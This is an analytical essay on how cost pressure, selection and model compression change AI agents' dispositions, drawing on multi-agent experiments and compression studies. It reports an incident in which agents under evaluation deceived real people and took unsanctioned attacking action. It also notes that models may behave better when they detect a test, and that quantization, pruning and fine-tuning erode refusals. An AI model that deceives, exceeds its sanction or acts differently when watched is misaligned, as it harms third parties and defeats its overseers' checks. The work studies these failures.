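Charging for tokens made accuracy collapse, even though the market did not reward wrong answers. The neutral populations, which had no selection, tended to become more accurate and wordier, although with only ten runs this could be chance. If the tendency is real, rewriting weakly restored these traits, but selection overwhelmed the effect. The success of the fines is also less impressive when compared with the neutral condition, since accuracy rose by 57 percentage points with fines and by 29 without selection.

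Selection in the token market was extremely strong. An agent that used 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder. Their instructions contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation".

An operator would soon notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The researchers agree that poor agents are unlikely to succeed where someone checks the work, but point out that in some fields nobody can or does check it. The experiment didn't measure honesty. The agents were not trying to mislead anyone, but they submitted answers they had barely worked out, and a buyer who relied on them would be no better off than one who had been lied to.

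### Copying the winners in games

In games between agents, copying the winners sometimes favours cooperation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes an early experiment from Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). For ten generations, agents played a game in which they could donate resources to one another. The top half of each generation survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation increased among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o and didn't reliably increase with Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no neutral condition, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that passing on advice might itself have changed the strategies.

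Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models. Each model wrote strategies for the prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, a cooperative or a neutral attitude, in response to three styles of prompt. Every pair of strategies played 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated a population of 12 agents, four with each attitude. Agents with higher scores left more copies, each replacing another agent, until all 12 had the same attitude.

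Without selection, each attitude would take over in a third of the runs. The cooperative attitude took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. In the other two, neutral strategies took over slightly more often, but they cooperated about 99% of the time with partners that weren't aggressive. In every combination, aggressive strategies took over less often than they would by chance, in 2% to 27% of runs.

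Retaliation explains much of this. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 3, but if the partner then defects too, each earns 1. Over 1,000 rounds, a player who always defects against a partner that retaliates immediately averages about 1 point per round, while two cooperators average 3. When the prompt asked for a strategy directly, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies averaged 1.08 points per round against its cooperative ones.

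Mistakes make cooperation harder to sustain, because a partner may retaliate against a defection that nobody intended. When Zúñiga Bolívar reversed 10% of moves at random, aggressive strategies took over more often in all 12 combinations. A tougher test kept these mistakes and made eight of the 12 agents aggressive at the start. Aggression would then take over 67% of the time by chance, and it did so between 52% and 77% of the time. It beat chance in only three combinations, all with Gemini models. So even here selection rarely favoured aggression, although a mostly aggressive population usually stayed that way.

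Large anonymous groups produced much worse results. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies with either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude. The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with an agent. Users compared their earnings with those of a random peer and were more likely to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more.

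The agents played three games of 20 rounds each. One was a public goods game. In another, a group avoided a disaster only if at least half its members contributed. In the third, players harvested a shared resource that could run out. The table shows the share of users whose agents had a collective attitude after about 2,000 generations. It also shows the group's total earnings, on a scale from 0% (the worst possible outcome) to 100% (the best).

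| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Contributing in the public goods game costs more in a large group, because a contributor gets back half of their contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single out a free-rider, and if they stopped contributing in protest, everyone suffered.

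Willis and colleagues suggest another reason why small groups did better. If half of all agents have a collective attitude, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such agents. Those groups can earn a lot, and other users then copy their members. A group of 64 would almost never consist entirely of collective agents.

The selfish agents in this study were following instructions to be selfish. Selection made that instruction more common but didn't turn cooperative agents into selfish ones. The simulated users also responded only to earnings, but real users may stay with a product out of habit or because switching is inconvenient.

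Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tried giving agents a common rule. The agents harvested a shared resource for up to 50 rounds, and a run ended early if the resource collapsed or an agent starved. Agents that could learn from higher earners but had no common rule lasted 17.6 rounds on average, hardly longer than agents with neither (16.2 rounds). Agents that voted on a rule each round but couldn't see how others were doing lasted 27.1 rounds.

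The difference was especially large when the agents started out selfish. With a vote and no imitation, these agents lasted 38.2 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents who imitate others may copy whoever is temporarily ahead, which in this game can mean whoever is overharvesting.

### An agent that deceived people to complete a task

In July 2026, during a routine evaluation of AI agents' hacking abilities by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the agents deceived people who were not part of the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), they took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The agents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

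In October, AISI published an analysis of why one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned attack. Anthropic tested newer models in a simulation of an incident involving Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates Anthropic called concerning.

The incident shows that a capable agent may deceive people to complete a task. It is weak evidence that cost pressure makes agents less honest, because nobody had chosen this agent for being cheap or compared it with a more honest, more expensive one. The testers had deliberately given it open internet access and turned off some safety filters, and its task was to carry out an attack. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Prolonged deception also uses a lot of tokens, so an operator trying to save money would have had a reason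 to stop it.

Newer models take fewer harmful actions in the simulation, so the developer seems to have restored some of their honesty, which would count against premise 5. But the lower rate doesn't show how much honesty the developer has restored, because a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in deployment.

### Who can check, and who comes back

Cooperation held up best when the same two agents dealt with each other many times and could see what the other had done. Deception did well when a client chose only once, based on statements it couldn't check. Repetition alone wasn't enough to sustain cooperation. The groups of 64 also played 20 rounds together, but their members couldn't tell who had held back.

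This conclusion is tentative because the experiments differ in other ways. The bidders could talk and therefore lie, while players in the games could only cooperate or defect. Outcomes also depend on the model, and in Zúñiga Bolívar's results, a model's developer predicted the outcome better than its generation did. A direct test of the explanation would copy the most successful bidders while varying how often the client caught a lie, and none of these experiments did that.

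A support agent can face both situations in one conversation. If it says that a parcel will arrive on Friday, the customer knows by Saturday whether that was true, but a customer told that a warranty covers water damage may never find out. Suppose one buyer in 50 files a water-damage claim and discovers the lie. That is far below the one in nine needed to favor honesty in the earlier example, even though the customer there had a 90% chance of coming back. An operator who keeps copying the instructions that sell best could end up with an agent that is reliable about deliveries but misleading about warranty exclusions.

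Customers may increasingly send AI agents to do their buying, which could make checking much cheaper. At $2 per million input tokens, reading a 30,000-token warranty policy costs 6 cents. That is low enough for Frank's argument to apply, provided the buyer's agent reads the policy. If it relies on the sales pitch instead, sellers can train their agents to persuade it, much as El and Zou trained theirs on simulated customers.

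## Curiosity and reflection: who gains from looking beyond the task

When an agent is buying something, reading the warranty helps with that purchase. A curious agent looks beyond its task, and a reflective one asks whether the task, or its own way of doing it, is right. Curiosity and reflection often help with later tasks or benefit other people, so whoever pays for the tokens has less reason to fund them than to fund reading the warranty.

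Deliberation, by contrast, is thinking about how to do the task well. Suppose a shop tells its support agent to send a discount code to every customer who has complained this year. An agent that deliberates avoids sending two codes to someone who complained twice. If it also reflects, it might ask whether the shop wants to reward complaints, since customers who hear about the codes may complain more. If it looks into why complaints doubled in March, it is being curious.

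### When curiosity pays

A detour pays for itself, on average, if:

chance of a discovery × gain per later task × number of later tasks > cost of the detour

Suppose the support agent spends 5 cents exploring the courier's tracking system, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a shortcut that would save 1 cent on each later complaint. The expected saving is a thousandth of a cent per later complaint, so exploring saves money on average only if more than 5,000 complaints follow.

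Short contracts reduce that number. If the shop will handle only 2,000 more complaints before it changes supplier, the 5-cent detour returns 2 cents on average. Short trials put a curious agent at an even greater disadvantage. An agent that makes this detour on every complaint in a 1,000-complaint trial spends $50 on detours and can expect to save about $5, because a discovery helps only with later complaints. It also has a 37% chance of discovering nothing. An operator would probably reject this agent even if it would have paid for itself over several years.

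An agent without memory can't use a discovery on later tasks. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) define a curious agent as one that predicts how its surroundings will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions partly to learn from them, and remembers what it has learned. They argue that few current agents do all of this.

Memory is improving, however. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes in the coding tool Codex when a job outgrows the amount of text it can read at once. But a note, like a paragraph in the operator's instructions, costs money each time the model reads it. If the support agent re-reads a 200-token note about the shortcut at each of ten steps, the note costs 0.4 cents per complaint. That cuts the saving from 1 cent to 0.6 cents per complaint, so the detour now needs about 8,300 later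 complaints to pay for itself.

Rivals can reduce the return further by copying the discovery. Suppose 20 shops use the same courier and each expects 2,000 more complaints. If they could all use the shortcut, the 5-cent detour would be worth 40 cents to the group but only 2 cents to the shop that pays for it. Each shop does better by waiting for another to look. Even a shop with enough complaints to justify the detour may soon lose the saving if its rivals copy the shortcut and cut their prices.

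### Agents that ignore what they find

Cost pressure is unlikely to remove exploration that the task requires. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way around unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Buyers can see the value of that skill whenever an agent has to learn an unfamiliar program.

Agents do less well with useful information they weren't looking for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In AppWorld, a set of everyday digital chores, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The open model gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. In a set of command-line tasks, the tested agents found the planted file in about 80% of runs but opened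 or ran it in only 37% to 50%. When agents ignored a solution, their reasoning typically didn't mention it, so they don't seem to have suspected a trap.

This kind of curiosity helps with the task. When Engländer and colleagues told agents to explore before acting, scores on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the planted file from 11% to 37% of command-line runs. An operator who lowers the effort setting could therefore reduce the agent's curiosity as well as its deliberation. But a special file-editing tool raised scores on software repairs while making agents less likely to investigate the solutions they had found.

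A specific task can also make agents look around less. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed ten models in simulated public offices, such as a city drawing up its budget, with records that contained gaps and overdue reviews. Under open-ended instructions, agents read the records in 97% of runs but wrote something or set themselves a task in only 19%. When told to write a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86% of runs but read the records in only half.

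Much of the free exploration was wasteful. Across all the runs, agents used 27% of their turns to re-read files, which an operator could cut without losing anything. Letting agents act on what they find is also risky, and their discoveries are less useful if someone has to check the resulting work. When told to see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one of the planted problems in 87% of runs, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

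Operators also receive advice on limiting exploration. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests a "retrieval budget", under which the agent answers an ordinary question after one broad search and searches again only if it still lacks something it needs. This is sensible for a question about opening hours, but it would stop the support agent from looking up the suspicious batch of kettles once it had enough information to close the ticket.

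### Whether reward training narrows exploration

Training may also reduce exploration. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers reward a model for answers that software can check. The model can then get better on its first try but try fewer approaches overall, an effect researchers call diversity collapse.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of its tries, and after training it always solves the first and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 10% to 50%. But with 64 tries at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

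*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model can already solve. This training adds little to what the model can solve with many tries, but keeps strengthening the approaches it already favours. A model trained only on problems it had not yet solved in its training attempts solved more problems on difficult tests within 256 tries than the original model did.

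*BODHI* (2026) measured how much models' reasoning varied in meaning. Models continued each of 200 unfinished pieces of reasoning 128 times, and another model grouped the continuations by meaning. Reward-trained models produced less variety. A reward-trained model also explored fewer of the valid routes in mazes.

How much diversity reward training removes depends on the rest of the model's training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared three versions of a model. In one, reward training removed 37% of the original model's diversity on school mathematics problems. In another, it increased diversity on most tasks, possibly because earlier training had already reduced it so much. The third, which received only reward training, kept a median of 94% of the original diversity.

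Imitation may narrow exploration more than rewards do. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small search agent on 200 problems, one with rewards for correct answers and the other by imitating expert solutions. They then gave both versions and the original model 64 tries at each of 100 questions in which the second search depended on the result of the first. The original model solved 77, the reward-trained version 81 and the imitation-trained version 73.

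The gain from 77 to 81 could easily be due to chance, since it came from five newly solved questions and one lost. The gap between the two trained versions is more convincing. The reward-trained version solved nine questions that the imitating version couldn't, while the imitating version solved only one that the reward-trained version couldn't. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) also found that imitation reduced the variety of moves in board games more than was needed for the gain in accuracy. Showing the model several equally good moves for each position partly prevented this.

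Developers can counter the narrowing with an exploration bonus, an extra term in training that favours variety. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), this bonus kept outputs more varied on two sets of mathematics problems and improved accuracy. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) instead protected rare words that can open a new line of reasoning. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests reached 60.17%, an improvement of 2.66% over earlier methods. Developers have a commercial reason to use these methods because a model that stops trying new approaches also stops improving in training.

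These results are only indirect evidence about curiosity. Many of the experiments track entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a model's next token is. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that entropy can fall because a model has lost valuable strategies or because it has dropped errors or redundant wording. A model that can solve an equation in ten ways may still have no tendency to look into anything else. To study honesty and deliberation, experimenters have at least changed the incentives or the thinking budget and measured how the models behaved. But none of the experiments described here selected agents for profit and then measured whether they still investigated things their task didn't require.

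### The costs and benefits of reflection

The case against reflection is that it slows the work and irritates people. An agent that questions an instruction has to wait for an answer, and one that refuses loses the job. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result, so it may stop when the user expects it to continue. The guide offers operators instructions that push the model back towards action, including one that tells it not to add unsolicited warnings about hypothetical risks. For GPT-5, OpenAI suggested telling coding agents to proceed and document their assumptions rather than ask people to confirm them.

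Reflection can save money because people sometimes give mistaken instructions. Suppose answering an agent's question takes $1 of an employee's time, and fixing the result of a mistaken instruction costs $200. Asking saves money if more than one question in 200 catches a mistake. An agent that questions every instruction will probably fall below that rate, but one that asks only when something looks wrong could easily exceed it. If the mistake would also expose the operator to a lawsuit, asking is worth even more.

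Reflection can also save tokens. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave four models planning problems and warned them that some might be impossible. The models rarely recognised the impossible ones and wasted resources trying to solve them. The most expensive strategies cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without improving average success. A brief check of whether a problem was solvable might have avoided some of that expense, but only if the models could tell.

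An agent may also need to question a complaint about its work. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that break correct work because a user mistakenly says it is wrong. When agents reviewing software patches recorded what they had checked before they read the complaint, they almost stopped making this mistake.

Operators can see the delay when an agent stops to reflect and ask a question, but they have no record of the mistakes this prevents. An operator who compares two agents over a few weeks may therefore keep the one that never asks, even if its mistakes cost more in the long run.

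### An instruction that defeats its own purpose

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested agents on lawful requests that work against the user's own aims. In one, the user asks the agent to protect confidential files by setting their permissions to 777, which instead lets every account on the computer read and change them. Deliberation helps the agent apply the command correctly to the whole folder, but the agent compares the command with the user's reason for giving it only when it reflects.

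A short warning costs a fraction of a cent and could prevent a leak, though it may annoy a user who is sure of the instruction. Reflection should have a good chance of surviving cost pressure here because the user both chooses the agent and suffers the harm. But the user may never learn of the mistake, or may not connect a leak months later to the agent.

Shayegani and colleagues tested nine models on 90 tasks, including some with ambiguous requests or harmful content hidden in files. The models mostly failed to reflect, and showed a tendency to pursue the goal blindly in 81% of cases on average. Instructing them to pause and reflect before each step reduced this rate from 63% to 21% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84% to 44% for GPT-4.1.

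An agent may notice a security problem and go ahead anyway. In one run, o4-mini reasoned that 777 permissions were insecure and recommended a safer setting, but then typed 777. The operator paid for that reasoning and got no benefit from it. Selection for lower cost would remove this kind of reflection, and the user would be no worse off.

Evidence on reflection is more limited than evidence on honesty or deliberation because every task in this benchmark was designed to bring out blind behaviour. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a more reflective agent would interrupt a sound instruction. Without that rate, we can't tell whether the reflective prompt's benefits would justify using it in ordinary work.

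The models are also from 2025, and newer ones appear more careful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had harmful or unintended outcomes in 2.4% of cases on an internal test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covers more than reflection, but the improvement suggests that developers can restore some reflection. They can also reduce the delay it causes. In Codex, Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An operator can still undo part of this by telling the model to act first and skip the warnings.

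Reflection has less commercial support when users don't want to be questioned. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In some, the model wrote complete messages for users to send to romantic partners, and some users later regretted sending them because the words didn't feel like their own. Severe cases of the problems they studied were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

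In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to judge answers by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes rated the riskier answer higher. Training on such judgments could therefore reward an agent for writing the message straight away, although asking what the user wanted to say might have prevented the regret.

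## Dispositions lost as a by-product of making models cheaper

Training that rewards the wrong answers can remove a disposition. A model can also lose one without such training, because its knowledge, skills and habits all depend on the same billions of parameters. A change that makes the model cheaper to run can alter any of these traits, and engineers usually check only some of them afterwards.

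Suppose the shop replaces the model behind its support agent with a compressed copy at half the price. In a trial on 1,000 complaints, the copy resolves 80%, the same share as the original. Unlike the original, the copy will give one customer's address to another. Nobody in the trial asks for someone else's address, so the shop doesn't notice the change and adopts the copy.

Most researchers who study such losses measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, because refusals are easy to count. Refusal isn't one of the four dispositions in question, but it is a reasonable stand-in because developers deliberately train models to refuse, and refusing doesn't raise the scores that engineers usually check after compressing a model.

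### Rewards for measured work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 how strong rewards can damage work that nobody measures. In their model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and effort on one makes effort on the others harder. If the employer pays only for the task it can measure, the employee shifts effort to that task from the others. One of their examples is a teacher who earns a bonus for pupils' test scores and so spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. An employer who cares about both kinds of work may do better to pay a fixed salary with no bonus.

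The argument applies fairly well to training for shorter reasoning, even though nobody chooses to shirk when a model loses a disposition. It applies because a length penalty discourages the model from using tokens for anything except a correct answer.

The argument also applies to the engineers, who have limited time and whose colleagues judge them by accuracy and speed. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) suspect that this has shaped the whole field. Researchers usually test compression methods on factual knowledge, which the compressed models in *UniComp* kept much better than multi-step reasoning.

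The theory applies less well to a change such as rounding a model's parameters. Rounding doesn't move effort from one task to another, so the theory gives no reason to expect unmeasured behaviour to get worse rather than better. We have to test the rounded model to see how its behaviour changed.

### Shorter reasoning

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It takes models that other researchers had trained or modified to reason more briefly and compares each with its original. The tests were 400 harmful requests, a set of harmful multi-step tasks for agents, questions whose answers weren't in the accompanying text, and an exam in 29 languages. The table shows most of the results for Qwen3-8B, the model on which the paper compares the most methods.

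| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognised | Reasoning tokens per harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 682 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 553 |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 61.3% | 76.2% | 505 |
| Told to "Be concise." | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 880 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 500 |
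| Preference training | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 648 |

L1 uses reinforcement learning to control how long a model reasons. The L1-Exact version gave safe responses to 40 fewer of the 400 harmful requests than the original model, but it was better at recognising unanswerable questions and scored 2.3 points higher on the multilingual exam. TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the reasoning, lost more on the exam (5.6 points) than on harmful requests (3.5 points).

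The last row shows Zeng and colleagues' own method, which they call alignment-aware. They trained the model on pairs of answers in which the better answer was also shorter. This shortened reasoning by 19.3% on two mathematics tests with no loss of accuracy, but reasoning became slightly longer on two sets of competition problems. Safe responses to harmful requests fell by 3.8 points instead of 10. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the choice of pairs and how much from the training method.

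The amount of reasoning saved does not explain the differences. TokenSkip used fewer tokens on harmful requests than either version of L1 and kept far more of the safe responses. A closer comparison comes from a DeepSeek model whose parameters engineers blended with another model's in several ways. The original used 1,378 tokens per harmful request and responded safely to 71.5% of the requests. One merged version used 438 tokens and responded safely to 75.2%, while another used 439 and responded safely to 64.0%. The version that used the fewest tokens, 224, also responded safely to 75.2%.

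Zeng and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the losses. Training for brevity may overwrite parameters that safety depends on, or it may cut the reasoning in which the model would have considered the harm. Neither explains the "Be concise" row, where safe responses fell by 5.8 points even though the instruction changed no parameters and made the model reason for longer on harmful requests. Perhaps an instruction to be brief also makes a model more inclined to carry out the request.

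What a model loses also depends on the model. When L1 shortened the reasoning of the much smaller DeepScaleR-1.5B, safety hardly changed, but the share of unanswerable questions the model recognised fell from 51.0% to 34.6%. That is closer to a loss of honesty than of safety. A support agent with the same defect would make up an answer when the warranty didn't settle a customer's question.

To compare methods across models, the study combines safety and length in one score:

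score = (safe responses ÷ original safe responses)² × √(original length ÷ new length)

A score above 1 counts as a net benefit. A version of QwQ-32B trained to reason more briefly scored 1.02 because it used about half as many tokens, although its safe responses fell from 64.2% to 54.2%. A model that cut its reasoning to a quarter could lose 29% of its safe responses and still score 1. Zeng and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the raw changes next to the score. A buyer who looks only at result per dollar makes a similar trade without seeing those changes.

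Brevity and safety can also improve together, as they apparently did in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained to finish tasks in fewer tokens.

### Lower precision

A model usually stores each parameter as a 16-bit number, which can take about 65,000 values. Quantization rounds these numbers to save memory. A 4-bit copy has sixteen possible values for each parameter, plus a scaling factor for each small group of parameters. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, 4-bit quantization shrank an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes. Anyone with the original can make such a copy, often with a single command.

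The usual methods for making a cheaper copy of a model are designed to keep the copy's internal calculations close to the original's. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that this objective includes nothing to prevent a loss of safe behaviour.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized copies of six models with their originals. In nine copies, a standard measure of text quality held steady or improved while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points as its refusal rate fell by 68. Seven of the nine were made with two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Formats that kept five or more bits changed refusal by less than 3 points. All six models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

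Rounding can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested Llama 3.2 3B on 400 prompts written to trick it into helping with something harmful. The original complied with 45.0% of them and a 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of the same model refused 23 points less often than the original, although on different prompts.

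Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. The random errors moved the models' behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. The change under rounding therefore came from the particular pattern of errors. Another common 4-bit format left the behaviour unchanged.

The model of idle dispositions assumed that a fixed share of copies loses the disposition in each round. But if rounding strengthens a disposition about as often as it weakens it, lower precision would make agents more varied without making the disposition rarer overall. Kadadekar's count covers only copies that lost refusal, so it can't be used to tell whether this happens. Even if the average stayed the same, one copy that lost the disposition could be used in thousands of agents.

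Averages can also hide changes within a single model. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes a study of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, while overall bias scores moved by less than 2%. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) found that when three models got questions wrong that they had answered correctly before compression, they were often still quite confident. A support agent that misstates a warranty's terms with its old confidence will mislead customers, even if no one has ever rewarded it for a sale.

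Cost pressure itself limits how far operators will compress a model, because too much compression can make the model use more tokens. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) reduced a small reasoning model to three-bit precision. Its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average reasoning length grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In about half of its failures, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

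They addressed this by making the model less likely to produce words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". This shortened the reasoning of five quantized models by 12% to 23% on average, mostly without reducing accuracy on mathematics, science and coding problems. But those words can also begin a useful check, and mathematics tests wouldn't show whether a support agent had stopped checking its replies for misleading sentences.

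### Pruning

Pruning removes the parts of a model that seem to contribute least. The engineer runs some sample text through the model, estimates how much each parameter affects the output, and sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero. Some methods remove whole layers instead. According to *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), safety behaviour is vulnerable because it relies on a small number of specialised parameters that matter little for ordinary text, so pruning treats them as redundant. Earlier research cited in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) found that removing as little as 3% of a model's parameters could compromise its safety.

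The damage varies a great deal, though. Von Rad and colleagues used the same method to remove half the parameters from two models. The Llama model kept its entire safety score but only 40% of its reasoning score, while the Qwen model kept 77% of its safety score and 79% of its reasoning score. Testing only reasoning would therefore have misled an engineer about which model had become less safe.

Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, how much safety a model retained showed no relationship to how much task performance it retained (a rank correlation of −0.04). For truthfulness, which here covers misinformation, invented facts and flattery, the correlation with performance was at least 0.73. An operator who checks only that a compressed model still does its job may therefore protect some of its honesty by accident, but these results provide little evidence about whether it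 will volunteer true information that would lose a sale.

The sample text influences what pruning keeps. When von Rad and colleagues replaced general web text with reasoning problems, a pruned Llama model's score on school mathematics rose from 36.9% to 55%. Pruning can also be adapted for safety. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* protects the parts of the model involved in refusing and reports refusal rates up to 50% higher than an ordinary method with the same amount of computation. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing parameters linked to unsafe answers raised refusal on one test from 55.7% to 93.2%. Ordinary methods do not always do harm. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) reports broadly stable scores on tests of truthfulness, bias and ethics, but warns that such tests are an imperfect guide to behaviour in use.

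### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". The teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student to make its probabilities similar. The student learns only from the examples its developer chooses, so if none of them calls for a refusal, distillation does not train the student to refuse.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used a standard collection of harmless instructions to distill three teacher models into students that already refused most harmful requests. They formatted the examples either as plain text or in the chat format the models use in deployment. On one safety test, the Gemma student complied with 16% of harmful requests before distillation, 19% after distillation with plain text,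 and 51% after distillation with the chat format.

The chat format also made the student better at following instructions, raising its score from 22.4 to 30.2, compared with 23.6 for plain text. A developer who compared the two students on usefulness alone would pick the one that had stopped refusing, so the loss of refusals, which began as a by-product, would then spread by selection.

The choice of format made most of the difference. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the format the student saw, but their figures for Gemma suggest that the teacher's and student's formats both mattered, because compliance stayed between 17% and 18% when only the teacher or only the student used the chat format.

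### Fine-tuning an agent for one job

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of a particular job. A small fine-tuned model can often do that job about as well as a large general one, at a much lower price. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken a model's safety. Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that compression could also weaken it, and that pruning often did more harm than quantization. Later work has extended the fine-tuning result to agents.

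Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on ordinary examples of using websites or writing code. After training, Llama 3.1 8B completed 22% of harmless web tasks, up from 2%, and 62% of harmful ones, up from 24%. Part of the increase on harmful tasks came from the model getting better at using websites. Refusal is a cleaner measure, and it fell from 32% to 8%.

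On web tasks, the other two models rarely refused before training and refused slightly more often afterward. On coding tasks, all five models refused less often after training. The refusal rate fell from 20% to 3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash but only from 40% to 37% for GPT-4o mini.

The likely cause is that training taught Llama to begin every response with an action. When Llama refused a harmful web task, its response always began with "I cannot". The training examples contained no harmful requests, so their responses all began with an action. Even training on school mathematics can have some of this effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on it substantially weakened the safety of two models, whereas a method that preserves the internal patterns behind refusal largely avoided the damage.

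Lost safety behavior is easy to restore once someone notices. *Q-realign* (2026) restores safety while quantizing a fine-tuned model, and takes less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a model with 7 billion parameters. Hahm and colleagues made agents refuse far more harmful tasks by adding a short, automatically chosen opening to their responses. This lowered performance on harmless tasks by about 2%. An operator who has never tested for refusal has no reason to use either method.

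### The case for small specialists

Operators have a financial reason to do much more fine-tuning of this kind. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue that most of an agent's work is repetitive and narrow, such as sorting requests or filling in a form for another program. By their figures, a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. They recommend using small models by default and calling a large one only for difficult steps.

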